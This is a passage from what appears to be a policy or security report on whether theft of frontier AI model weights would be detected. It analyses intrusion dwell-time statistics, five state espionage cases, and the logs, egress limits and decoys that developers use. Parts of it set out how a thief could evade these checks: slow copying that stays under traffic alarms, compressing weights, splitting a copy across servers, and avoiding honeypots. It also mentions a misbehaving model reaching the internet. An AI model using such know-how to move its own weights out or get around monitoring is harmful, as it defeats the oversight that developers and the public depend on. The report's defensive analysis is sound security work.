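Mandiant's distribution for 2024 shows how much undiscovered intrusions could change the median. About 45% of that year's intrusions lasted a week or less, 63% lasted 30 days or less, and 87% lasted six months or less. The published median was 11 days. If there were another 25 similar but undiscovered intrusions for every 100 of these, the true median would be the 63rd of 125, which lasted about 30 days, nearly three times the published figure. With 72 undiscovered intrusions for every 100 discovered, the median would be around the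 86th, at almost six months. With 100 or more, it would have no finite value. The published figures give no basis for choosing between these assumptions.

Dwell-time statistics omit some intrusions only temporarily. A spy who entered in 2024 and is discovered in 2029 will appear in the statistics for 2029, so the figures for a recent year always leave out intrusions that are still in progress. But an intruder who copies a file, removes the traces and leaves may never appear, because a later search of the network would find nothing.

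The bias can also make better detection look like worse detection. Suppose that, in the example, a new technique uncovers 16 of the 25 hidden spies, each after 400 days. Investigators now have 31 espionage cases, about twice as many as before, and the middle one lasted 400 days. The published espionage median therefore rises from 120 days to 400.

Similarly, Mandiant's median dwell time for Europe, the Middle East and Africa rose from 106 days in 2016 to 175 in 2017. Mandiant attributed the rise to national police forces expanding their victim notification programmes and uncovering old attacks. In many of those cases, the attacker was still active when the police notified the victim.

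The median can also stay the same while detection gets worse. If the spies in the example became better at hiding, so that victims discovered only five of the forty, still after 120 days, the published espionage median would remain at 120 days. A security team or government that watched only this number would not notice that ten more spies were going undetected.

### Ransomware and the mix of cases

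Ransomware shortens the median because the attackers announce themselves, often within days, however poor the victim's security is. Adding 80 ransomware attacks to the invented example, each revealed by the attackers after 5 days, brings the total to 155 investigated cases and halves the overall median to 5 days, even though nobody has become better at detecting intruders.

The published series shows the same effect. In 2023 the median dwell time fell from 16 days to 10. Mandiant (2024) presented the fall as evidence of "meaningful improvements in their defensive capabilities" by organisations worldwide, but also thought ransomware was the likely driver, having risen from 18% to 23% of its cases. Google Cloud (2024) acknowledged that ransomware helps reduce dwell time but still called the result a big win for defenders. An article for the RSA security conference had already noted the influence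 of ransomware on the 2020 median of 24 days.

Defenders probably did improve over the decade. The median dwell time for intrusions that victims discovered themselves, which excludes cases revealed by a ransom note, fell from 56 days to 9. But more ransomware would lower this median too, because victims found 41% of the 2025 ransomware cases themselves, and an attacker about to encrypt every file is easier to find than one quietly reading email.

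The median can also rise because the mix of attackers changes. Mandiant uses the term "threat cluster" for a set of related activity that it tracks as the work of one attacker. Between 2024 and 2025, espionage groups doubled from 8% to 16% of the threat clusters it observed, while financially motivated groups fell from 55% to 41%. Ransomware also fell from 21% of investigations to 13%, according to the reposted CSO Online article. Espionage groups stay longer than extortion groups, so a year with more espionage and less extortion will have a longer median even if every victim defends itself as well as before.

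The 2025 figures also include IT workers whom North Korea places in remote jobs under false identities, mainly to earn money for the state. These workers have every reason to keep their jobs as long as possible, and they use logins their employers gave them. Their median stay was 122 days, the same as for espionage. They account for most of the malicious insiders in Mandiant's cases, and insiders were the starting point for 6% of the 2025 intrusions where Mandiant could identify one.

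Mandiant attributes the rise from 11 to 14 days largely to espionage and the North Korean workers. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, gave a somewhat different explanation, that the rise probably reflects attackers' growing sophistication, particularly in evading defences. Mandiant's clients may have faced more spies of the usual skill, or the spies may have become harder to find, and a security team would want to respond differently in each case.

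A small change in the mix of cases would be enough to explain the whole rise. About 13% of the 2024 cases fell between the median of 11 days and the 30-day mark. If they were spread evenly, roughly 52 of every 100 cases were discovered by day 14. If four of every 100 cases were replaced with intrusions lasting longer than two weeks, keeping the mix of the rest the same, that share would drop to 50% and the median would become 14 days. Since discoveries probably cluster towards the earlier days, the real number might be five or six, which is still small compared with a doubling of the espionage share.

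This calculation doesn't prove that the mix was the cause. One threat cluster can account for many investigations or only one, so a doubling among clusters may not mean a doubling among cases. Mandiant also found fewer intrusions that ended within a week and more that lasted between a week and six months, which fits both explanations. Comparing the espionage median over several years would help distinguish them, although that median is missing the same cases.

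### Another firm's figures

Trustwave, another security firm, published dwell-time figures from hundreds of data breach investigations. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Median Dwell Time for Hackers Drops to 49 Days* (2017), Trustwave's median fell from 80.5 days in 2015 to 49 in 2016. Mandiant's fell from 146 to 99 over the same period.

Both firms found that dwell time was falling, by about two-fifths for Trustwave and one-third for Mandiant. Both also found that victims who discovered an intrusion themselves did so sooner than those who heard from outsiders. Because the firms have different clients, their agreement makes it less likely that either finding is peculiar to one firm's clients.

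Trustwave's and Mandiant's figures differ a great deal. For 2016, Trustwave's median dwell time was 16 days for intrusions that victims found themselves and 65 days for those that others reported. Mandiant's medians were 80 and 107 days. The firms probably investigated different kinds of attack on different kinds of organisation. A company using these medians to estimate how quickly it would notice an intruder would therefore get very different answers from the two reports.

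The comparison also can't show how many intrusions both firms missed. Each firm investigates only after an intrusion is discovered, so both series leave out undetected intrusions, even if their figures agree.

### What the figures are good for

Dwell-time statistics show that intruders can go undetected for years. Of the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2024, 7.5% had lasted more than a year and 0.5% had lasted five years or more. These figures count only known intrusions, so they don't depend on guesses about hidden ones. Someone planning for the theft of model weights will learn more from these long cases than from typical ones.

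The espionage median of 122 days can also serve as a minimum, because counting undiscovered intrusions would lengthen it, as would finding the true start of cases whose early traces have disappeared. If Mandiant's espionage cases are typical of the ones that come to light, then at least half of all espionage intrusions on similar organisations last 122 days or more before anyone notices. They may not be typical, because victims who catch a spy within hours may not need to hire anyone, and their absence makes the median longer. The figure could be too high or too low for a developer of frontier models, which has better defences than most organisations and more determined attackers.

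Dwell times can also be compared with the time an intruder needs. Google Cloud reported that Mandiant's red teams, which attack clients with their permission to test their defences, take an average of five to seven days to reach their objectives. In half of the 2025 cases the intruder had at least 14 days, and in half of the espionage cases at least 122. Terabytes of weights may take longer to remove than the files a red team usually targets, and a developer may guard them better. Even so, a spy discovered after four months has probably already taken a copy, so the developer's report to the authority would probably come after the theft was complete.

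California's reporting deadline is 12 days longer than New York's, but neither begins before the intrusion is discovered, which by the same figures would take at least 122 days in a typical espionage case that comes to light.

Dwell-time statistics don't show how likely a victim is to discover an intrusion at all. That calculation requires the total number of intrusions, and Mandiant knows only how many its clients brought to it. Red-team exercises come closer, because the testers know about every attack they made and can count how many the client noticed. But the results apply only to one organisation and the methods its testers used, and a state service that has spent years preparing may use different methods.

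## State espionage that stayed hidden for months or years

Dwell-time figures don't show how intruders escaped notice or what eventually exposed them. Five cases from the past decade give some of those details. Governments and investigators have linked four to China and one to Russia, with varying confidence. The intruders went unnoticed for a month to more than five years, and in each case investigators left an important question unanswered.

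### BRICKSTORM

BRICKSTORM is a backdoor, a hidden program that lets an intruder get back into a system at will. Since March 2025 Mandiant has investigated intrusions that used it at law firms, technology companies and businesses that supply software or services to others. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) attributes the intrusions to groups with suspected links to China and reports that the intruders stayed undetected for 393 days on average. This average isn't directly comparable with the median of 122 days for espionage in general.

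The intruders installed the backdoor on appliances, such as firewalls at the network's edge and the software that manages virtual servers. These often can't run ordinary security programs. Organisations often have no complete list of their appliances, and their security teams don't monitor them or collect their logs centrally. From the appliances, the intruders used genuine passwords to reach other systems, so a company with good protection on every laptop could still miss the intrusion.

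In several cases the intruders logged in to a company's internal code repository and downloaded whole collections of source code. They also read the email of developers and system administrators. Yoder and colleagues thought these victims offered more than ordinary espionage targets, because the victims' data could help the intruders find new software flaws and their systems could give the intruders access to other companies. AI developers keep their code in similar repositories, where an intruder using an engineer's password is hard to distinguish from the engineer.

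Mandiant often couldn't establish how the intruders had first got in, because the victim had already deleted the logs from that time. Mandiant describes 90 days as the standard period for keeping logs. A company that followed this standard and discovered an intruder after 393 days would have logs from only the last 90, so it might be unable to tell whether the intruder had copied anything valuable in the first 303 days.

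Some intruders had removed the BRICKSTORM backdoor before anyone looked for it, but several Mandiant customers discovered it by scanning old backups. They knew what to scan for because of evidence from earlier victims. But the intruders didn't reuse the same copy of the program or the same internet addresses from one victim to the next, so a security team that searched for the exact traces left elsewhere would probably have found nothing. Mandiant therefore advised companies to look for patterns of behaviour, such as a firewall logging in to an employee's computer.

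Discovery didn't always end the intrusion. At one victim, the intruders installed another backdoor after the investigation had begun, which suggested to Mandiant that they were watching the response. In 2026 Kutscher reported that backdoors of this kind routinely survive clean-up and restarts. The devices they run on have so little storage that investigators often find few traces to confirm an intrusion or show what the intruder reached. Kutscher also estimated that attackers now start exploiting new software flaws an average of seven days before a fix is available, so they may get in even if a company installs every update promptly.

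Mandiant removed customers' details before publishing its findings. Outsiders know that this campaign reached technology companies and took source code, but they can't tell which companies were involved or whether any of them trained AI models.

### SolarWinds

The SolarWinds operation reached thousands of organisations through one supplier. SolarWinds, a Texas company, sells Orion, a program for monitoring computer networks. Intruders entered its systems by September 2019 and hid a backdoor in Orion's updates, which the company began sending to customers in March 2020. Up to 18,000 customers installed an affected update. The intruders pursued only a small share of them, which the White House put at nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. The US government attributed the operation to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service.

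The backdoor escaped notice largely because it arrived in a genuine update with SolarWinds' own digital signature, and because a program that monitors networks is supposed to connect to many systems.

FireEye, a security firm that then owned Mandiant, exposed the operation in December 2020 after becoming a victim itself. Its staff noticed a second phone registered to an employee's account, asked the employee about it and learned that it belonged to somebody else. They found that the intruders had stolen the tools FireEye used to test its clients' defences, then traced the intrusion to Orion. FireEye announced the theft on 8 December and the corrupted updates on 13 December, about 15 months after the intruders entered SolarWinds.

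The company that discovered the SolarWinds operation investigated intrusions for a living, so it was unusually well equipped to follow up a strange phone. The US Justice Department had come close to the same discovery six months earlier, the journalist Kim Zetter reported in Wired in 2023. In May 2020 its staff saw unusual traffic from a server running a trial version of Orion. They brought in Mandiant and contacted SolarWinds, whose engineers found no flaw in the program. The department also told CISA. Despite these steps, the operation stayed hidden until December because nobody understood that the Orion update itself was the cause.

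SolarWinds never publicly established how the intruders first got in. It later found signs of their activity from January 2019, which would mean they were inside eight months longer than first thought.

### Storm-0558

In 2023, one Microsoft customer's alarm led to the discovery of a wider intrusion, in which intruders read the email of senior US officials. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel of officials and industry experts that examined major cyber incidents, described the case in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board considered the intruders, whom Microsoft calls Storm-0558, to be affiliated with China. They entered mailboxes at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, including those of the commerce secretary and the ambassador to China, and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

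Microsoft's email service admits people who present a digital pass signed with one of the company's secret keys. The intruders obtained a key that Microsoft had issued in 2016 and meant to retire in 2021, and they used it to sign their own passes. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but because of a flaw, the service also accepted it for company and government accounts and treated the intruders as legitimate users.

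The State Department noticed unusual activity on 15 June 2023. The next day its security staff saw several alerts from "Big Yellow Taxi", a rule they had written themselves. The rule used a log of mailbox access that Microsoft supplied only with a more expensive licence, which few if any of the other victims had bought. The log alone would not have been enough, since the Board heard that few organisations analysed it in detail. The activity could have been normal, and the rule had raised false alarms before, but the staff rated the event as moderate and contacted Microsoft the same day. CISA specialists were already at the department, searching for intruders at its request, but the department's own monitoring caught the activity first.

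Microsoft initially assumed that the intruders had used stolen passwords or infected devices. It took ten days to discover that they were forging access tokens. Until then, it knew about the intrusion into a customer's mailboxes but not about the more serious theft of its own signing key.

The other victims depended on Microsoft to tell them. On 23 June it told the Commerce Department about an intrusion on 21 June, but logs later showed that the intruders had first entered on 6 June. The department asked for older records to do its own assessment. Microsoft could provide only some of them, because it had not collected the detailed log for customers without the expensive licence. In Britain, Microsoft first reported three affected accounts and then found more victims.

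The length of the intrusion is also uncertain. Microsoft dated the first access to 15 May, a month before the State Department noticed, and the Board said the intruders had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks. The Board also heard that the intrusion might have begun earlier, since logs were normally kept for only 30 days.

The intruders may have stolen the key much earlier. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses, and in September 2023 it announced that they had probably taken the key from a file saved after a system crash, which they had reached during a 2021 break-in to its network. It soon realised that it had no evidence of such a file. It admitted this to the Board in November but didn't correct its public statement until March 2024. Storm-0558 did break into Microsoft's network between April and August 2021, through the device of an engineer whose company Microsoft had bought.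 If the intruders took the key then, Microsoft didn't know about the theft for about two years.

A signing key, like model weights, stays in place when a thief copies it, and Microsoft's teams could find no trace of the copying even when they knew what to look for. They learned of the theft because Storm-0558 used the key on Microsoft's own service, where a customer was keeping logs. Someone can run stolen weights without using the developer's service, so the kind of evidence that exposed Storm-0558 would not exist.

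The delay that mattered was in detecting the intrusion. Once the State Department noticed it, disclosure came quickly. Microsoft disabled the key on 24 June and published an account of what had happened on 11 July, less than four weeks after the first alert.

### Volt Typhoon

Intruders who only want to keep their access can be quieter than those who read email. Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group, entered American communications, energy, transport and water companies. In *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, announced on 7 February (CISA, 2024), US agencies reported signs that the group had kept access to some victims for at least five years.

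The group studied its targets before entering, including their security measures and the usual behaviour of their staff. It relied mainly on genuine accounts and tools already in the victims' systems, and selectively deleted logs. Once inside, it did little except explore the network and renew its access. At one organisation, it probably copied the database of user names and scrambled passwords from three servers over four years. Some victims were small organisations with limited security, but larger organisations depended on their services.

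American agencies learned much of this while helping victims respond to intrusions. They had first described the group publicly in May 2023, together with private companies, and then realised that the activity was part of a wider campaign. They could say only that the longest stays had lasted "at least five years", so these may have begun even earlier.

The agencies assessed with high confidence that the group was preparing to disrupt infrastructure in a crisis or war, rather than conducting ordinary espionage, partly because its targets offered little intelligence and it took little data. This limits what the case implies about AI developers, since copying terabytes of weights involves more activity that a security team might notice than occasionally checking that a password still works. But a thief could be just as patient, entering a developer's network years early and doing almost nothing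 until there was a model worth stealing.

### NXP

The Dutch company NXP designs and makes chips for cars, phones and industrial equipment. A group known as Chimera had access to its network from late 2017 to early 2020 and transferred large amounts of sensitive data, according to van Gerven's *Chinese hackers siphoned data from NXP’s network for two years*, which summarises an investigation by the Dutch newspaper NRC. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeting of Dutch chipmaker NXP* (2023) lists China as the suspected sponsor and reports that the intruders monitored employees' communications and stole chip designs.

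The NXP intrusion is the closest of the five cases to a theft of model weights. The intruders wanted a private company's most valuable designs, they worked through employees' accounts, and NXP could still use and sell everything they copied. They got in even though NXP required a second proof of identity at login, according to Computable, a Belgian technology publication.

The intruders at NXP were discovered through an investigation at another company, not by NXP's own security systems. In autumn 2019 the airline Transavia noticed a break-in to its reservation systems, and the security firm Fox-IT found that the intruders had been connecting to internet addresses in Eindhoven, where NXP has its headquarters. The same group had attacked both companies. If it had used separate connections for each victim, or if Transavia had missed its own break-in, the group might have stayed in NXP's network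 much longer.

Kutscher's point about missing traces applies differently to NXP, where investigators knew who had probably been in the network and for how long, but van Gerven reported that it was unclear which designs and software had been taken. *Chinese spies had acces to Dutch chip maker NXP's systems*, in NL Times, reported that NXP acknowledged the theft of intellectual property but said it had suffered no material damage. It also reported that the intruders had access until spring 2020. If so, they kept their access for some weeks after NXP discovered them, which the company says happened in January.

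In the risk section of its annual report for 2020, NXP told investors that it had become aware in January of that year of "a compromise of certain of our systems", and that the compromise had caused no material harm to its business. The passage doesn't mention a foreign state, stolen designs or that the intruders had stayed for two years. The public learned these things from NRC in November 2023, nearly four years after NXP became aware of the intrusion.

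The SEC's rule on disclosing material incidents didn't apply in 2020, but a company with the same facts today could also conclude that the incident wasn't material and file nothing. A competitor that benefits from stolen designs may take years to release a product, and the product may not show where its ideas came from.

### What the cases have in common

| Case | Time before discovery | Who exposed it | When the public learned | What investigators could not establish |
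|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRICKSTORM | 393 days on average | Mandiant's investigators, and some victims who scanned old backups | 2025, without victims' names | In many cases, how the intruders first got in |
| SolarWinds | About 15 months in SolarWinds' own systems | FireEye, a customer and victim | December 2020 | How the intruders first got in |
| Storm-0558 | About a month in the mailboxes; perhaps two years for the key | The State Department, a customer and victim | July 2023 | How and when the intruders obtained the key |
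| Volt Typhoon | At least five years at some victims | US agencies, with help from private companies | May 2023, and more fully in February 2024 | When the longest stays began |
| NXP | A little over two years | Fox-IT, while investigating another company | A brief notice in annual reports; details in November 2023 | How much the intruders took |

SolarWinds, Microsoft and NXP all learned of their intrusions through somebody else's work. FireEye and the State Department found intruders in their own systems, but both were unusually attentive customers, and their findings led back to suppliers that had noticed nothing. All three discoveries also depended on a detail that could easily have been different: a phone registration that somebody queried, a licence that most customers hadn't bought, and a break-in at an airline.

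One discovery could then lead to many others. Microsoft identified 21 more affected organisations after the State Department's call, and SolarWinds' customers could check their systems once FireEye had explained what to look for. These cases support breach reporting, because one victim's report can help others find intrusions they missed. The Justice Department's experience in 2020 shows that the report must also contain enough detail for someone to recognise the cause.

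The outsiders could help because they shared something with the victim. FireEye ran the same software as the other SolarWinds customers, the State Department used the same email service as the other Storm-0558 victims, and Transavia had the same attackers as NXP. An intelligence service that stole weights from a single developer, with methods and addresses it had used nowhere else, would leave outsiders much less to find. But developers share suppliers with other companies, and another intelligence agency might learn of a theft by spying on the thief.

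### What discovered cases can prove

All five cases are known because somebody discovered the intruders. They show that state-backed groups can stay hidden for months or years inside organisations including a major software company and a security firm. Selection bias doesn't weaken this conclusion, since one real case is enough to show that this is possible.

These cases don't show how common long concealment is. Like the dwell-time figures, they leave out the spies nobody discovered. They also leave out most of those caught within hours, since a government board is unlikely to spend months reviewing an attack that failed. Without knowing the size of either group, nobody can say whether long stays are rarer or more common than these cases suggest.

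Famous cases will also include a larger share of outside discoveries than intrusions as a whole, because a company that catches a spy by itself can keep the matter private. When an outsider discovers an intrusion, at least two organisations know about it, and the outsider may be a security firm that benefits from publishing what it found. Victims were the first to discover the intrusion in 52% of Mandiant's 2025 cases, although that figure covers criminals as well as spies.

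Storm-0558 allows a slightly better test, because Microsoft could identify the organisations that hadn't noticed the intrusion as well as the one that had. Of 22 organisations, one raised the alarm, which gives a rough detection rate for that intrusion. The rate may be too low, because the State Department's discovery ended the intrusion before others had more time to notice it. It may also be too high as a guide to similar campaigns, because a campaign that no victim noticed would not be available to study.

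A campaign with more victims is more likely to be noticed. Suppose each victim has a 1 in 22 chance of noticing, independently of the others. The chance that at least one notices is then 64% for a campaign against 22 organisations and less than 5% for a theft from a single organisation. With 100 campaigns of each kind, the public could hear of about 64 wide ones and 5 narrow ones, and might wrongly conclude that spies usually attack many organisations at once.

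The real chance of noticing an intrusion differs from one victim to another, and victims that use the same service tend to have the same blind spots. A frontier AI developer probably watches its most valuable files more closely than the average organisation watches its email. If its chance of noticing a theft were one in two, half of such thefts would be discovered. But there are only a few frontier developers, so a theft of weights would usually resemble the narrow campaign, and discovery would depend mainly on one organisation's security team.

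A careful intelligence service can limit its targets to reduce the risk of detection. Storm-0558's key could have opened almost any account on Microsoft's email service, and Microsoft believes the group limited its targets partly for this reason.

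## What copying model weights leaves to be noticed

A thief who targets a single developer leaves little for outsiders to find, so discovery depends mostly on the developer's own records. The intruder has to get into an account or a machine, read the weights, usually assemble a copy somewhere inside the network, and then move it out. Each step can leave log entries, but engineers and automated programs do most of the same things every day, so the entries may not raise suspicion.

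### The records of a theft

Login records show which account connected, from which device and when, and some companies also record what administrators do in each session. An intruder using an engineer's password is easier to spot in these records when few people have access, so RAND's 2024 study proposed limits on access for its third security level. At most 100 people could run their own code on the weights through a channel that restricts its output, 50 could work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and 20 could copy them. Some experts RAND interviewed thought weights couldn't be secure unless only a few dozen people had access, while others thought such a deep cut was unnecessary or impractical.

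Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a further check on employees who need the weights. They must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, which expires after a limited time. A thief who steals one engineer's account then has to deceive someone else, and an investigator can compare the stated reason with what the account did. But programs that load weights to answer customers presumably can't wait for approval each time, so an intruder who took over one might avoid the check.

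When an intruder reads the weights, the storage system can log which account opened the files. RAND expects this logging even at the lowest of its five security levels. If the developer encrypts the files, a key management system can also log each request for the decryption key. An intruder who wants to hide the read then has to deal with both logs.

Neither record looks unusual by itself, because training programs save and reload the weights, researchers load them for tests, and the servers that answer customers load them whenever they start. If a developer runs 1,000 copies of a model and restarts each one once a week, the restarts produce about 143 complete reads a day, and the thief adds one. Nobody would notice the extra read by counting, but the developer could find it by matching every read to a server start, an experiment or an approved request, and investigating any left over. The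 strange log entry in the invented theft could have been one of these unmatched reads.

OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* points out that a developer has to decrypt and deploy weights before anyone can use them. An intruder who controls a running server could therefore copy them from its memory, and the logs would show only the ordinary read and key request from when the server started. Confidential computing, in which the processor isolates data while using it, is meant to prevent such copying. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was important, although in 2024 the versions for AI chips didn't protect against someone with physical access to the machine.

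Thieves often gather stolen data on another machine before sending it out, so that they can compress, split or encrypt it. This might show up as a large new file, heavy traffic between two internal machines or a change to a storage area's permissions, but researchers cause all of these too. RAND's second security level accepts that a developer may have several untracked copies of its weights, because researchers move them to other servers, as long as the developer protects every copy and regularly searches for violations. The third level allows only a few centrally managed copies and no direct reading of the files outside an isolated network. RAND noted that many existing workflows didn't meet this standard, including popular software for debugging models and studying their internals. A thief can take an untracked copy without touching the main store or its logs.

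When an intruder sends a copy of the weights out, network equipment can record how much data each machine sent and to which address. A developer that rents cloud storage may not have even this record, because an intruder with the right permissions could copy the files directly to another account at the same cloud company, and the data might never pass through the developer's firewall. The main evidence would then be the cloud company's logs, and some of the detailed ones exist only if the customer has turned them on. Anthropic requires partners that run its models to have audit logs, so those partners may also hold some of the evidence.

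A thief with access to the building could avoid the network by copying the weights onto a memory card, since a terabyte fits on one the size of a fingernail. Door records, camera footage, disk inventories and logs of devices plugged into servers might show the theft. To guard against physical theft, RAND recommends regular searches for unauthorised devices at its third security level and a ban on phones, laptops and USB sticks near the weights at its fourth.

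### How slowly a thief can copy a terabyte

One trillion parameters at one byte each take up about 1 terabyte (TB), or 8 trillion bits. A thief could send that over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection in under 14 minutes. A security team would have a good chance of noticing such a fast transfer, but a patient thief can send the data far more slowly.

The table uses three dwell times from earlier sections: 14 days, the median for all of Mandiant's 2025 cases; 122 days, the median for espionage; and 393 days, the average for BRICKSTORM. The last column shows how long the same copy would take if no more than 50 gigabytes (GB) a year could leave the place where the developer keeps its weights.

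| Data to move | Steady rate over 14 days | Over 122 days | Over 393 days | Time under a limit of 50 GB a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 TB, the full model | 6.6 Mbit/s | 760 kbit/s | 236 kbit/s | 20 years |
| 500 GB, compressed to half a byte per parameter | 3.3 Mbit/s | 380 kbit/s | 118 kbit/s | 10 years |
| 100 GB, a tenth of the full size | 660 kbit/s | 76 kbit/s | 24 kbit/s | 2 years |

The highest rate in the table is roughly that of one high-definition video stream. Copying the full model over 393 days would take about as much bandwidth as streaming a song.

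RAND warned that a thief may not need to copy a model at its full size. Models still perform decently with only four bits per parameter, so a thief can discard much of the precision before sending anything. Many models also consist of partly separate sections, and RAND thought that even a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous capabilities. It advised developers to assume that the useful part of a model is at least ten times smaller than its size in memory, because thieves will probably find more ways to shrink it.

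These rates assume that the intruder starts copying on the first day. If the intruder needs half of the 122 days to reach the weights, the rate needed to copy the full model doubles to about 1.5 Mbit/s, which is still small.

A thief who takes 393 days to copy the weights, however, ends up with a model that is more than a year old. If the developer replaces or retrains it in the meantime, the thief may be left with parts of two versions that don't work together. An intelligence service might well prefer to finish in two weeks, even at a greater risk of detection.

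### Alarms on peaks and limits on totals

A common kind of alarm alerts the security team when traffic rises unusually far above normal. Suppose a data centre sends customers an average of 2 gigabits per second, and the alarm sounds when traffic is 20% above that. A thief who kept the extra traffic just under 400 megabits per second could copy the whole terabyte in under six hours. Copying it over 14 days would raise traffic by only a third of one percent. Making the alarm more sensitive would cause it to go off every busy afternoon. If the normal level is calculated from recent weeks of traffic, a slow theft can also become part of it.

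Copying is easier to notice if the developer monitors traffic leaving the weight store. The store normally sends data only to the developer's own servers, so a connection from it to an unknown outside address is suspicious however slowly it transfers data. A thief therefore has good reason to send the weights through a server that already communicates with customers.

A fixed limit on total outbound data works without a baseline of normal traffic. If only 50 GB can leave in a year, a thief who copies slowly still gets no more than 50 GB that year, even if nobody is watching. The limit can also help a security team discover the thief, because using up the allowance slows or stops legitimate work, and employees will want to know why.

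RAND's fourth level, meant to stop most operations by leading state services, includes a limit of this kind. Together, all the connections out of a protected site could carry perhaps 5% of the weights' size per year, or 50 GB for the model in the table. The developer would enforce this with hardware, such as cables that can't carry more, because an intruder might change a limit set in software. RAND said choosing the right percentage needed more research.

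A limit on outgoing data would also restrict what the service sends to customers. If a token of text takes up about four bytes, 50 GB a year allows roughly 400 tokens per second, enough for perhaps ten customers at a time. A developer could give each server its own allowance, but then an intruder who controlled twenty servers could take a different twentieth of the model from each and have all of it within a year. The developer could exempt answers to customers, but intruders would then try to disguise weights as answers. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. Both groups may be right about different systems, since a research cluster that returns short results could accept a limit that would be unworkable for a public service.

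RAND's figures for researchers show how easily a limit can be too generous. At the third level, RAND suggests capping the output from one kind of research access at less than 1% of the weights per year, but it also suggests allowing each approved researcher 1 GB a month. A single researcher using that full quota would take more than 1% of a 1 TB model within a year. Fifty accounts, RAND's example of a maximum, could together take 600 GB in a year, more than the whole compressed model. One stolen account would need over forty years to take that compressed copy, so the quota limits a lone insider well but does little against an intruder who controls the system that issues the accounts.

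These limits on outbound data are worth having only because the weights are large. They do little to protect the techniques behind AI models, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues studied, because techniques can leak through a conversation or a visible screen. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also note that access to the weights can reveal some of those techniques.

### What developers say they do

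Anthropic's 2025 report describes the most specific protection, egress bandwidth controls, which restrict how much data can flow out of the secure environments that hold its weights. The company described them as preliminary and experimental. In a shorter announcement, the company said it expected the limits eventually to be low enough that a thief would find it very difficult to copy the weights before being detected, even with extensive access to Anthropic's other systems. Anthropic also said that building the controls had forced it to learn how data was leaving its systems, which improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks.

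The controls combine both methods by limiting the flow of data and letting security systems block unusual traffic. How well they work against a patient thief depends on how low the limits are, and Anthropic gave no figure. The report also excluded attackers as capable as national intelligence agencies from the scope of the protections, along with insiders who could request access to the weights. The company was mainly trying to stop criminals and less privileged employees.

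In August 2026 OpenAI announced changes prompted partly by its own models' growing hacking abilities. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists stronger protection and encryption of weights, restricted network access and more monitoring. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it had designed its new network controls so that an intruder who took over one program couldn't reach the internet through that program alone. It was also removing some permanent access rights and improving its collection and monitoring of security logs. These measures would hinder a human thief as well as a misbehaving model. OpenAI published no limit on outbound data, and its work on collecting logs suggests that some of the records a theft investigation would need were incomplete.

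The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends one of RAND's security levels for each dangerous capability it tracks. But it refers to the principles behind the levels and leaves out RAND's specific measures, so it does not commit the company to any particular limit on outbound data.

A control is weaker where it has exceptions. An intruder who learns which project may send large files out doesn't need to defeat the limit on outgoing data that applies to everyone else. OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* argues that exceptions are sometimes vital for research, with other safeguards to compensate for them. Anthropic's 2025 report listed reducing the exceptions to its controls, and the ways around them, among its remaining tasks.

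RAND's 2024 study concluded that no developer could yet reach its fifth security level, protection against the highest-priority operations of the strongest states, and that some of the necessary measures might take five years to develop. Other groups have since begun turning the levels into detailed standards. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the first version of one for the fifth level, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in May 2026. Its text on *Security Architecture* calls for physical limits on bandwidth at the boundary of the area that holds the weights, to stop a theft even if other defences fail. In August, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposed a design for buildings that only run trained models, with links that carry data in only one direction.

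These plans and standards don't show that any developer has built such a system. The agenda of a July 2026 workshop held by NIST (2026), the US standards agency, lists talks on a standard for RAND's third level, the new standard for the fifth level and a government framework for securing AI data centres.

### Decoy files

A decoy file, a kind of honeypot, removes the need to tell a thief's reads from an engineer's. RAND gives the example of a fake copy of the weights on a poorly secured server that no employee has permission to use. Because nobody has a legitimate reason to open it, a single read is enough for an alert, whereas a single read of the real weights would go unnoticed among hundreds. Anthropic lists honeypots among its protections. RAND recommends keeping most employees unaware of which decoys exist, so that a disloyal employee can't avoid them.

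RAND included decoys from its third level upwards but acknowledged that many of its experts thought they didn't work. A careful intruder watches which files the staff use, then opens only those. An intruder who copies weights from a running server's memory doesn't need to look for files. Backup and search software can also cause false alarms by opening files that no person has asked for.

Even a genuine alert proves only that someone opened the decoy. The developer would know that it probably had an intruder and roughly when, but would need other records to establish whether the intruder found the real weights. The alert would still help considerably, because investigators would know which account and which days to examine first. A decoy also takes few resources, so the developer loses little if it catches only careless thieves, provided that the security team doesn't treat a lack of alerts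 as evidence that there is no intruder.

### After the copy has left

A thief can run the copy on machines that are disconnected from the internet, so using it changes nothing in the developer's records. A developer could prepare to recognise a stolen copy, for example by training the model to give a distinctive answer to a secret question. This would identify a copy that a thief offered to the public, but not one inside an intelligence agency, because the developer couldn't ask it the question.

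A thief might eventually release a product that behaves much like the stolen model. But training another model on the original's answers, known as distillation, can produce a similar resemblance without any theft of weights. Distillation leaves evidence in places such as sign-ups, payments, internet addresses and patterns in the questions, but not in the weight store's logs, because the distiller never opens the files. RAND recommended adding up activity across all users as well as for each one, because a distiller can spread the work over many fictitious accounts.

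A developer can watch its public service closely and still miss a theft of weights from its storage. Discovering that a rival had trained a model on its outputs could even make the developer more likely to miss the theft. If the rival's model closely resembled its own and it found millions of queries from that rival, the queries would seem to explain the resemblance, and the developer might never check whether somebody had also copied the weights.

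## How long records must last, and who should hold them

A developer investigating whether somebody copied its weights a year ago can only use records made at the time. Its findings therefore depend on choices it made before it suspected anything, such as how long to keep logs, which machines to cover and who else should hold copies of the logs.

### What each retention period loses

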